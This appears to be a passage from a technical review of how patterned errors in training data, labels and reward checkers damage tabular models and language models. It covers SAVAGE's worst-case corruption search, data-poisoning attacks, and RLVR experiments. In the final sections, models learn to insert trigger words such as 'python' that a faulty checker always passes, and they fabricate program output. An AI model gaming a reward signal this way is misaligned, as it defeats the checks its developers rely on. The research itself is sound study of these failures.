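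### Predictable gaps in census tables

To see how often real gaps follow a pattern, Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables, in which more than 1,100 columns had gaps. For each of these columns, they trained a model to predict from the other columns which cells were blank. The model's F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns.

If a scanner loses entries at random, the other columns don't help predict which ones it lost. The survey therefore rules out MCAR for most of these columns, with two possible exceptions. In a column that is more than 82% blank, a model that always predicts "blank" has an F1 above 0.9. If the scanner always loses two columns together, a blank in one predicts a blank in the other, even though the losses are completely random.

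The survey can't distinguish MAR from MNAR. Suppose a census always records employment status and leaves "hours worked" blank for everyone without a job. These gaps are MAR and perfectly predictable. The gaps left by high earners who withhold their income are MNAR, but a model can predict many of them too, because education and occupation are good predictors of high income.

Azad and Kukar (2025) note in *A Critical Perspective on MNAR Data* that most research on filling in missing values still concentrates on MCAR, with some attention to MAR.

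### How the search works

SAVAGE represents an error pattern with a dependency graph and a rule. The graph's nodes are the clean columns, their corrupted versions and some random noise. Arrows run to each corrupted column from everything that affects its corruption. For example, if self-paying patients are more likely to leave their wages blank, an arrow runs from insurance status to recorded wages. The graph leaves out how the clean columns affect one another.

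The rule gives a range for each column that has an arrow, and the probability that a row within all of those ranges is corrupted. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's repayment record is missing with a probability of 95% if the applicant belongs to a minority and the bank rejected the application, and is never missing otherwise. The program draws a random number for each row and deletes the entry if the row meets the conditions and the number is below the probability. The same format works for wrong labels, where the program changes the label, and for selection bias, where it drops the whole row.

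The number of possible graphs grows exponentially with the number of columns, so SAVAGE searches on two levels:

- The upper level chooses the columns by beam search. It tries every rule that uses one column, keeps the few that do the most harm, extends each of them by one more column, and repeats. From a rule about work, for instance, it might go on to rules about work and age, work and gender, and work and race. It stops when the score no longer falls or the rules reach a maximum length.
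- The lower level chooses the ranges and the probability for each set of columns. It starts with a few random settings and sorts them into more and less harmful ones. It then tries a setting that resembles the harmful ones and not the others, and repeats this with the growing list of results.

Each trial corrupts the training data, reruns the whole pipeline and scores the model on test data, which are clean in most of the experiments. The search uses only that final score, so it works on any pipeline, including those with cleaning software whose inner workings the user can't inspect.

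Running a pipeline thousands of times is slow, so Zhu and colleagues added shortcuts. The search considers only rules that involve both the label and the column with the missing values. For slow cleaning methods, it uses a faster method to find the columns, then adjusts only the numbers. On a table of 3.2 million mortgage applications, they estimated that a full search would take 17.8 hours. A search on 1% of the rows took less than 20 minutes, and the patterns it found still lowered the AUC on the full table by more than 0.15.

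The reported scores probably exaggerate the harm a little, because the search uses the same test data to pick the most damaging pattern and to score it. This bias matters little for a table with tens of thousands of rows but could matter for one with a few hundred.

### Random and searched gaps in the same table

The main comparison uses Adult, a US census dataset of about 45,000 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhu and colleagues deleted values from the training data, repaired the gaps with an automatic cleaning method called BoostClean, and trained a logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities) and a small neural network. For the random baseline, they corrupted the data 100 times and kept the worst result. They also tried two poisoning attacks, Back Gradient and Gradient Cancelling, which sabotage a model by altering its training data. The table shows the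 AUC.

| Share of rows affected | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, worst of 100 random corruptions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, Back Gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, Gradient Cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression, SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, worst of 100 random corruptions | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
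| Neural network, SAVAGE | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Randomly corrupting half the rows did no more harm than randomly corrupting a tenth. The pattern that SAVAGE found for a tenth of the rows left the logistic regression only slightly better than chance. With 30% of rows affected, both models scored below 0.5, so they usually ranked a low earner above a high earner. Losing information can only lower a model's score to 0.5, so both models must have learned a relationship that was the reverse of the true one.

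This comparison is fairer than the one on 50 tables in that random and structured errors affect the same share of rows, but less fair in how thoroughly it searches for damaging errors of each kind. SAVAGE learns from every trial, while 100 random corruptions of such a large table are nearly identical, so keeping the worst of them changes little.

The damage also depends on the table. The paper lists only three columns for its version of Adult, which normally has 14 inputs. With so few columns, a model has little else to rely on when one is misleading, much as in the Car Evaluation table. SAVAGE did less damage on a table of police stops with 14 columns, few of them strongly predictive.

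Across four tables, gaps in fewer than 10% of the rows of a single column lowered the AUC by more than 0.05 for most of the cleaning methods. Filling with the median did worse than filling with the mean. In a yes/no column, deleting enough "yes" entries changes the median from "yes" to "no", so every gap gets the wrong answer, while the mean shifts only slightly. Random forests were the most robust of the models.

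### How a filled gap becomes a false sign

An invented example shows how a model can do worse than chance. A bank has records of 1,000 loans to people who earn 20, 40 or 60 thousand a year. It loses the incomes of all 300 low earners who defaulted. The mean of the other 700 incomes is 40 thousand, so the pipeline fills each gap with 40 thousand.

| Income in the table | Defaults in the true data | Defaults after deleting and filling |
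|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 of 400 (75%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| 40 | 150 of 500 (30%) | 450 of 800 (56%) |
| 60 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

A model trained on the filled table learns that low earners never default and that people who earn 40 are the riskiest, because the pipeline filled in 40 as the income of 300 defaulters. On new applicants with correct incomes, the model's AUC is 0.29, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on the true data. A logistic regression, which has to make risk either rise or fall with income, learns that risk rises slightly, and its AUC is 0.25.

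If the bank loses 300 incomes at random instead, the default rates among the recorded incomes remain 75%, 30% and 10% on average. The fill value is then 34, and the filled rows have a default rate of 46%, which is between the rates for 20 and 40. The AUC remains 0.75.

A missingness flag made every prediction correct in the emergency department example, but here it leaves the AUC at 0.29. The flag lets the model separate the 300 filled rows from the people who really earn 40, so it learns the correct risk of 30% for those people. However, the low earners whose income is still on record all repaid, so the model gives new low earners a risk of 0% and still ranks the three incomes in the wrong order.

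The two examples differ in when the values go missing. A doctor decides whether to order a test before anyone knows how the patient will fare, so new patients have the same kind of gaps. The bank lost the incomes after the loans had gone bad. New applicants have not yet repaid or defaulted, so their gaps can't follow the same pattern. Gaps caused by the outcome therefore produce a missingness shift.

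### Gaps that depend on a recorded label

The gaps in this example are MNAR because they depend on the lost income. Suppose the bank instead loses half of its defaulters' incomes, regardless of how much they earned. The bank always records who defaulted, so these gaps are MAR, but they still mislead a model. Among low earners with a recorded income, 150 of 250 defaulted, so the default rate appears to be 60% instead of 75%, as the odds rule from the song ratings predicts. The mean recorded income, which is used to fill the gaps, is now 36, and all 230 filled rows belong to defaulters. A flexible model would therefore treat a new applicant who really earns 36 as almost certain to default.

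Rubin's result lets an analyst ignore the cause of MAR gaps only if the analysis uses everything the gaps depend on, which here includes the label. An analyst could restore the original proportions, on average, by filling each defaulter's gap with a recorded income drawn at random from other defaulters. Filling the gaps with the overall mean instead gives defaulters an income of 36, as if they earned as much as everyone else, when their true average is about 27. Any imputation method that uses only the inputs has a similar problem, and pipelines often leave the label out because new cases don't have one yet.

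Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in conformal prediction, a method for putting a reliable range around a numeric prediction. The basic version, split conformal prediction, sets some cases aside, measures how far the model's predictions for them are from the true values, and makes the range wide enough to include, say, 95% of those values. The range will also include the true values for at least 95% of new cases on average, if they come from the same distribution as the cases set aside. A variant called CP-MDA-Nested extends the guarantee to data with missing values, but it assumes that which values are missing doesn't depend on the label once the inputs are known.

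The researchers tested both methods on the task of predicting disease severity, using a table of 442 diabetes patients. They used SAVAGE to create missing values in about a fifth of the training rows.

| Target coverage | Method | Coverage with clean data | Coverage with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Split conformal | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| 95% | CP-MDA-Nested | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| 80% | Split conformal | 80.0% | 70.8% |
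| 80% | CP-MDA-Nested | 81.6% | 73.5% |

At the 95% target, the share of patients outside the range more than doubled with both methods. The variant designed for gaps did no better than the basic one at this target but slightly better at 80%. The experiment did not include random gaps, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to the pattern. The results varied between runs by about two points at the 95% target and by four or five at 80%.

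### Patterns written by hand

The Shades-of-Null benchmark uses missingness patterns written by people. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) wanted patterns that reflect people's reasons for leaving questions unanswered, such as distrust or fear of discrimination. They tested 15 ways of handling missing values with six types of model on seven tables about lending, hiring, health and similar decisions, for a total of 29,736 pipelines. In some tests, the training and test data had the same kind of gaps. In others, the kind or rate of gaps changed between training and testing, or all three of Rubin's mechanisms occurred together.

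One of the tables describes 905 people in India, and the task is to predict who has type 2 diabetes. For this table, the researchers chose four columns that people might plausibly leave blank: family history of diabetes, regular medicine, physical activity and hours of sound sleep. At an overall rate of 30%, the three mechanisms looked like this:

- In the MCAR version, everyone had the same chance of a gap.
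- In the MAR version, women were twice as likely as men to have gaps in family history and medicine (20% against 10%), and people aged 40 or over were twice as likely as younger people to have gaps in activity and sleep.
- In the MNAR version, the chance depended on the answer itself. For example, people with a family history of diabetes left that question blank 25% of the time, and people without one 5% of the time.

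Deleting incomplete rows was usually the worst way to handle missing values. On the diabetes table, it lowered F1 by up to 0.1 when values were missing not at random (MNAR). Most of the other methods lost only about 5% of their F1 even when half the training rows had missing values. Missing values did more harm in the test data than in the training data. Two methods designed for MNAR data did no better than the leading general ones.

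Filling the gaps accurately also mattered little, as Le Morvan and Varoquaux had found. On the diabetes table, missForest recovered nearly all the true answers, while a method that put a dummy category in every categorical gap recovered almost none, but the resulting models had similar F1 scores. These results suggest that value-dependent gaps of moderate strength are often manageable.

Fairness was less predictable. Arif Khan and colleagues measured it on the diabetes table as the difference between men and women in the share of true cases the model found. This difference changed when the rate or mechanism of missing values changed between training and testing, and no method kept it stable in every setting. A pipeline that treats both groups equally during development may therefore stop doing so when the pattern of missing values changes.

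Zhu and colleagues then ran SAVAGE on the diabetes table to see whether the handwritten patterns had left anything out. They used value-dependent gaps in the training data and random gaps in the test data. With clean data, F1 was 0.95.

| Share of rows with gaps | Handwritten pattern | Pattern found by SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Zhu and colleagues tried five handwritten patterns, and none brought F1 below 0.86. The pattern that SAVAGE found at 10% creates missing values only for people with diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The researchers regard the use of the label as the key difference, since none of the handwritten patterns used it.

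SAVAGE's pattern differs from the handwritten MNAR pattern in more than its use of the label. The handwritten pattern spreads mild preferences over four columns, while SAVAGE concentrates the gaps in one column and follows a sharp rule. SAVAGE also tuned its rule on the test data, which helps more with 905 people than with 45,000. Testing a handwritten pattern that used the label would show how much of the difference in damage comes from the label alone.

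### A worst case is not a typical case

SAVAGE looks for the worst pattern, so its results don't show what usually happens. The paper's figures suggest that most patterns are fairly harmless. Zhu and colleagues used a dataset of 4,700 employees to predict who will resign. They tried all 5,619 possible dependency graphs for gaps in a single column, tuning the ranges and probability for each graph to do as much harm as possible. The table also shows how many graphs the search considers after applying its shortcut rules, which require the gaps to depend on both the label and the missing value.

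| Drop in AUC | All graphs | Kept by the shortcut rules | Excluded by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.08 | 4,885 | 1,250 | 3,635 |
| 0.08 to 0.16 | 514 | 375 | 139 |
| 0.16 to 0.24 | 204 | 128 | 76 |
| 0.24 or more | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 5,619 | 1,769 | 3,850 |

Even after this tuning, 87% of the graphs lowered the AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. Structure alone is therefore not enough to cause severe damage. The damage depends much more on what determines which values are missing. Of the graphs that the shortcut rules keep, 29% lowered the AUC by at least 0.08, compared with 6% of the others. The rules also keep all 16 of the worst graphs.

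An experiment on the Adult dataset supports this. With half the rows affected and gaps filled with the mean, the worst of 100 randomly chosen graphs left the AUC at 0.80, even with tuned ranges and probabilities, while the beam search lowered it to 0.39. The difference is surprisingly large because a table with three columns allows only a few dozen patterns of gaps in a single column, and 100 random choices should have found most of them. The experiment may have used more columns than the paper lists.

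Zhu and colleagues reply that the user decides which errors are realistic and that SAVAGE finds the worst case within those limits, so an "adversarial" error need not be rare or extreme. A user can cap the share of affected rows, restrict the columns that an error may depend on, or require that errors pass the organisation's validation checks. The result is a readable rule, so a user who finds it absurd can exclude it and run the search again.

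This is a good answer for a user who knows how the data were collected, but the result is only as realistic as the limits. In most of the experiments, the main limit was on the share of rows affected, which does not make a pattern plausible. Counting graphs doesn't show how common the damage is either, because the graphs are not equally likely in real data. Some of the harmful patterns have ordinary causes. For example, a researcher might take the diabetics in a study from hospital files and the healthy people from a questionnaire. If the hospital files often lack family history, whether that value is missing depends on the label, even though no one intended it.

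### Wrong labels concentrated in one group

In SAVAGE's tests, wrong labels and selection bias did more harm than missing values when the limit on affected rows was the same. On the employee table, either error in 25% of the rows brought the AUC below 0.45 for every cleaning method, about as low as missing values in 50% of the rows did. A wrong label directly changes what the model learns about the people in those rows, rather than hiding a value from it.

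In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested patterned label errors but did not search for the worst case. They used 22 types of model and 15 tabular datasets of 2,220 to four million rows. In each dataset, they chose a group whose records research suggests are prone to error, such as poor people in a dataset about high blood pressure. They changed 30% of that group's labels, mostly in one direction, and left all other labels unchanged, which made about 7% of all labels wrong. For comparison, they also changed labels at random throughout each dataset. The next table shows how random errors affected the AUC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the datasets.

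| Model | No errors | 10–20% random errors | 30–40% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT (decision trees designed for noisy labels) | 82.96 | 81.38 | 78.97 |
| CatBoost (standard boosted decision trees) | 83.95 | 81.92 | 78.77 |
| ResNet (a neural network) | 80.95 | 80.02 | 76.93 |
| Support vector machine (a linear model) | 78.26 | 76.39 | 71.83 |

For ResNet, wrong labels concentrated in one group lowered the AUC nearly as much as several times as many random errors did. The concentrated errors lowered it by 4.4% on average, although only about 7% of all labels were wrong. Random errors lowered it by 1.1% when 10–20% of labels were wrong and by 5.0% when 30–40% were.

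Jackson and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error at equal overall rates on the table about high blood pressure. The accuracy of CatBoost fell much faster when the errors were concentrated among poor people, who make up 24.9% of the rows. At an overall error rate of 10%, 40% of this group's labels are wrong, and at 12.5%, half are. As with the dogs photographed on grass, about half the labels in a group can be wrong even when the overall error rate is low.

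FT Transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each column, lost a third less AUC to concentrated errors than XGBoost. However, its results depended more on how carefully the researchers tuned it.

The overall score often did not reflect the damage. On tables about income and public health insurance, ResNet's AUC barely changed, but the model treated the affected group much worse than before. One measure compares the share of actual positive cases that the model finds in each group. Across the experiments, concentrated errors widened the gap on this measure by an average of 0.216.

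Accuracy was an even worse measure of the damage on a table about unemployment, where it stayed near 97% with and without the errors. Only about 3% of the people in that table are unemployed, so a model that predicts "employed" for everyone would score about as well. With the errors, the reliability of "unemployed" predictions differed much more between racial groups. For one neural network, this difference grew by 700%.

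Random errors can also make a model less fair, though less consistently. In a table about colleges, a 30% rate of random errors nearly doubled one measure of unequal treatment for a support vector machine, from 0.065 to 0.124, even though the errors did not depend on group membership. In a hospital table, the same rate slightly reduced the difference between groups. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how common each label is within each group. If few people in a group have the positive label, random changes can outnumber the correct positive labels.

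Methods designed to make models fairer gave limited protection. When Zhu and colleagues used SAVAGE to corrupt 10% of the labels in the Adult dataset, the F1 of a plain logistic regression fell from 0.555 to 0.32, and its true positive rate differed between groups by 0.22. Fair Sampler, which is meant to handle wrong labels, reduced that difference to 0.06, but its F1 was only 0.20. Reweighing increased the difference to 0.49.

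Checking only the labels of the group that a model performs badly on may also miss the cause. Zhu and colleagues picked 20 groups in Adult at random and used SAVAGE to search for the label errors that would most lower the AUC within each group. They compared the results with an existing attack that changes labels only inside the target group. In more than 90% of cases, SAVAGE caused over twice the damage, mainly because it could also change the labels of people outside the group.

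## Errors in the text and rewards that train language models

Language models learn from data in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, so every token is the label for the text before it. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems and a program marks them right or wrong. The errors in the training text are the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model's answers determine which mistakes the marking program makes.

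### Random tokens in training text

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, injected random errors into the training of a language model, an image classifier and an image generator. The language model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced a share of its targets, the tokens it had to predict, with random ones from its vocabulary of 50,257. They lengthened training so that the model saw the same number of correct targets at every error rate. At the highest rate, half the targets were random and training processed twice as many tokens as it did without errors.

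On clean test text, the loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The loss is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the true next token), so the typical probability of the true token fell from 5.7% to 2.8%. Most of this rise does not reflect a failure to learn. If a share e of the targets is random, the correct prediction for the corrupted data is

recorded probability of a token = (1 − e) × true probability + e/50,257

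The last term is tiny, so the probability of any reasonably likely token is multiplied by about 1 − e, and the loss rises by about −ln(1 − e). At e = 0.5 that is 0.69, close to the measured rise of 0.72. The likely tokens stay in the same order, as classes do under uniform label noise.

In further runs, Peng and Jin kept the number of training steps fixed, so random targets took the place of correct ones.

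| Share of random targets | Loss on clean text | Measured rise | Rise predicted by −ln(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | | |
| 9% | 2.98 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The difference between the last two columns shows roughly how much the errors reduced learning, and it never exceeds about 0.1. The model also did not memorise the random tokens. Its loss on the half-random training text was 7.60, about the same as that of a model that gave every random token the formula's probability of 1 in 100,000.

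Two features of the design made the errors easier to tolerate than those in a real corpus. The program drew new errors each time it used a passage, and the baseline run went through the text about 33 times, so no single error was repeated often enough for the model to learn it. The errors also affected only the targets. In real text, a garbled word stays garbled on every pass, and it is part of the context for the words after it.

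Training was also less stable. With half the targets random, it failed to converge at the usual batch size, and Peng and Jin needed batches twelve times as large. They compared the directions in which individual examples pushed the model's weights. For clean examples, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. For corrupted examples, the similarity was about 0, both with one another and with the clean ones, so their effects mostly cancel in a large batch. Rolnick and colleagues had found a similar benefit from large batches when image labels were wrong.

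### Why the image generator did so much worse

The image generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture of a requested class. Peng and Jin trained it on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels and used a separate classifier to check whether its pictures showed the requested class. The last column is the score with clean labels multiplied by the share of correct labels.

| Share of labels wrong | Image classifier, accuracy | Generator, pictures of the right class | Expected if the generator copies the error rate |
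|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 84.2% | 86% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 69.9% | 72% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 57.9% | 63% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.6% | 47% |

The pictures themselves stayed about as realistic as before, according to a standard measure of image quality. They just showed the wrong things.

Peng and Jin attribute the difference to how much information a model receives relative to how much it must produce. A classifier receives a whole image and predicts one label, and a language model receives a long passage and predicts one token, whereas the generator receives one label and must produce a whole image. Peng and Jin also argue that enough correct data outweighs random errors.

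The last column of the table suggests that most of the gap has a simpler cause. A classifier reports only the most probable class, which random errors rarely change. A generator draws samples, so if half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that has learned its data perfectly will draw something else half the time. On CIFAR-100, the generator's score fell from 65% to 17%, well below half its original value, so the errors must also have damaged learning there.

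By the same reasoning, the language model's good result depends partly on how it is measured. At 50% corruption, the model assigns about half its probability to random tokens, so text sampled directly from it would be about half gibberish. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid this.

Peng and Jin tested their explanation by comparing translation, where the input is usually short, with summarising news articles. They replaced half the target texts with the output of a barely trained model. As they had predicted, the loss rose more for translation (31.5%) than for summaries (17.9%). But this is weak support, because the tasks differ in much more than input length.

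The evidence on the amount of data is stronger. With half the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9% on 100 ImageNet classes, but only from 73.8% to 71.1% on all 1,000 classes with a fixed training budget. Doubling the training raised the latter figure to 74.8%. However, the larger dataset also had more classes, so random errors were spread more thinly across them.

Peng and Jin also tested errors that replaced the correct label with the next class on the list. With up to a third of the labels wrong, these fixed swaps did about as much harm as random errors, or less. With 23% wrong on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 74.1% with fixed swaps and 67.7% with random errors. But with half the labels wrong, which is the limit for errors that favour one class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.7% with fixed swaps and 85.4% with random errors.

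### How marking errors enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats three steps. First, the model writes several answers to one problem. Next, a checker, which may compare the result with an answer key or run a program against tests, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it looks right and 0 if it looks wrong. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so training weights the right answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. If all four get the same reward, nothing changes. GRPO, a common method of this kind, also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards.

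Suppose the answer key wrongly gives 17 for a problem. In supervised learning, every pass through the data pushes the model towards 17. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that in RLVR, a wrong label has an effect only if the model can produce that answer. If the model never answers 17, all its answers get 0 and it learns nothing from the problem. But if the checker wrongly passes a certain kind of answer, training makes that kind more common, which raises the checker's error rate.

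### The factor J

Errors that are random in this setting depend only on whether the answer is truly right. A wrong answer passes with a fixed probability, the false positive rate, and a right answer fails with another, the false negative rate. The average reward is then 1 − false negative rate for right answers and equal to the false positive rate for wrong ones. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

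If a share s of the answers is right, the group's average reward is the false positive rate plus J × s. Subtracting it gives these average pushes:

- right answers: J × (1 − s)
- wrong answers: −J × s

With a perfect checker, the pushes would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the strength of learning by J but don't change its direction.

If the checker gives the opposite reward 40% of the time, J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. When it scores one right and one wrong answer, the right one gets the higher reward in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and the lower reward in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Otherwise they tie. The difference between 36% and 16% is 20 percentage points, which equals J.

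Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, their simplest model gives

change in p per step ∝ −(J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

When J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, wrong answers become dominant. As long as J is positive, random errors change how long training takes but not its final result. At J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as it would without errors. The model must already get some answers right, because training can't strengthen an answer the model never produces.

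In the formula, the speed of learning depends on σ as well as J. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and J = 0.3. If all the checker's errors are false positives, 76% of answers pass and σ is 0.43. If all are false negatives, 6% pass and σ is 0.24, so learning is 1.8 times as fast. This agrees with experiments by Rad and colleagues on Python problems, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With no errors, it scored 20.8.

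### Maths training with 40% of questions flipped

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on 57,000 maths problems. For a random share of the questions, every right answer was marked wrong and every wrong answer right. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with none flipped. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero. The 72.02% and 75.85% figures are each model's highest accuracy during training, and its final accuracy may have been lower.

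Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, did not fit the theory. Its accuracy fell to 0 when rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning ability. Ability could matter because a weaker model produces fewer right answers to reward. If a model is right 2% of the time and 30% of rewards are flipped, only 4.5% of the answers that pass are right. For a model that is right half the time, the figure is 70%. On average, the rewards still favour right answers in both cases, but for the weaker model that signal is mixed with far more wrong answers that passed.

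Qwen may also have had most of the necessary ability before this training. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model's reasoning grew too long to finish. They conclude that training with rewards mostly brings out abilities from pretraining.

The test problems may have been in Qwen's pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when researchers trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations, correct rewards helped, but random or wrong ones brought at most small, unstable gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorised problems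 only partly explain the results, because models tolerate bad rewards on any task they are already good at.

This debate began when, according to Gupta and Joshi, entirely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so they should have produced no systematic gain. The gain largely vanished on a newer test, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The 72.02% therefore shows that this model can score highly on this test despite bad rewards, but it is poor evidence of how much a model can learn from them. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

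### Where random reward errors do lasting harm

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for every answer to a question because they expected that flipping the rewards for single answers would only slow training. But Plesner and colleagues found that single-answer flips did more harm on programming problems. When they flipped up to 15% of whole groups of answers, the best score stayed within 2 points of the score from training without flips. Flipping 10% of single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

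GRPO compares the answers to a problem with one another, which may explain this. Suppose all four answers to a problem are wrong. If every reward flips, all four get 1, and the model learns nothing, just as if all four had correctly received 0. If only one reward flips, that wrong answer scores higher than the other three, and training strongly reinforces it. Lv and colleagues used an older method, PPO, which instead compares each reward with a separate network's forecast.

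The claim that random errors only slow training also depends on training being able to run long enough. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The study fixed the number of passes through the data and used a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. With such a penalty, longer training may not close the gap, because errors weaken the push from the rewards and the penalty balances it sooner. Part of the loss may come from the set-up, though. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, improved the result with errors by about 6 points.

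### Wrong rewards tied to the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random reward errors with errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a computer can calculate the true answer, they could add any error to the checker's rewards and still measure true accuracy. Each run had 500 steps, and in each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

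| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
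| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the reward passed wrong answers containing a particular word, but by only 3.4 points when it passed half of all wrong answers at random. The runs did not contain equal numbers of errors. Under the first reward, the models learned to produce the word until nearly every answer passed, and this increase in errors causes the damage. Random errors can't increase in the same way because they aren't tied to any style of answer that a model could learn to produce.

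The two words had different effects because the models answered differently when they used them. After "Certainly", the models mostly went on to solve the problem as usual. Once every answer contained the word, all the rewards were equal and learning stopped at a middling level. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Training rewarded this approach even though it gave wrong answers, and it replaced the one that worked.

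To predict which it would be, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase. This is the average push that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker, so it is positive if the phrase tends to accompany right answers. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as the trigger, one per run. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that always passes | Share of answers with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
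|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A phrase that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common, but a rarer one tends to disappear before the model can benefit from it. Phrases that accompany right answers spread along with them, and accuracy then levels off too early.

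An error that applied only some of the time was much less harmful. When answers containing "python" were automatically marked correct half of the time, the models did not learn to use the word, and training was almost normal. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen got worse before partly recovering. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that number is calculated with a perfect checker, so it does not depend on how often the error applies. The average rewards explain the result better. If answers containing the word are always wrong, their average reward is 0.5, while the average reward for honest attempts equals the model's accuracy. Accuracy starts at only about 0.2, so using the word initially brings a higher reward, but the word is still rare at that stage. Once accuracy passes 50%, solving the problem brings a higher reward. When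 the error applies 80% of the time, using the word continues to bring the higher reward for much longer.

The checker's error rate before training would not have predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues also changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed but lowered final accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because it trained the model to guess consistently too high or too low. The effect of an error also depends on the starting model. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models had no effect on it.

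### Patterned errors that do less harm than random ones

The table also includes an exception to the idea that random errors understate the harm of real ones. Marking half of OLMo's right answers wrong at random lowered its score by 13.5 points, but marking every right answer in a common format wrong lowered it by only 0.5. The model could stop using the format, but it couldn't avoid random failures. In a more extreme test, the checker failed every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned almost as well as before, though later.

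A model cannot always avoid a checker's errors by changing the style of its answers. If the checker marks every answer in a subject wrong, regardless of style, the model learns nothing about that subject.

Wrong passes are also fairly harmless when the model can't easily trigger them. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that passed any answer whose length fell in a certain range. Most of these ranges were hard for models to hit, and the wrong passes usually only slowed training. The exception was a range around 300, close to the usual length of the model's answers.

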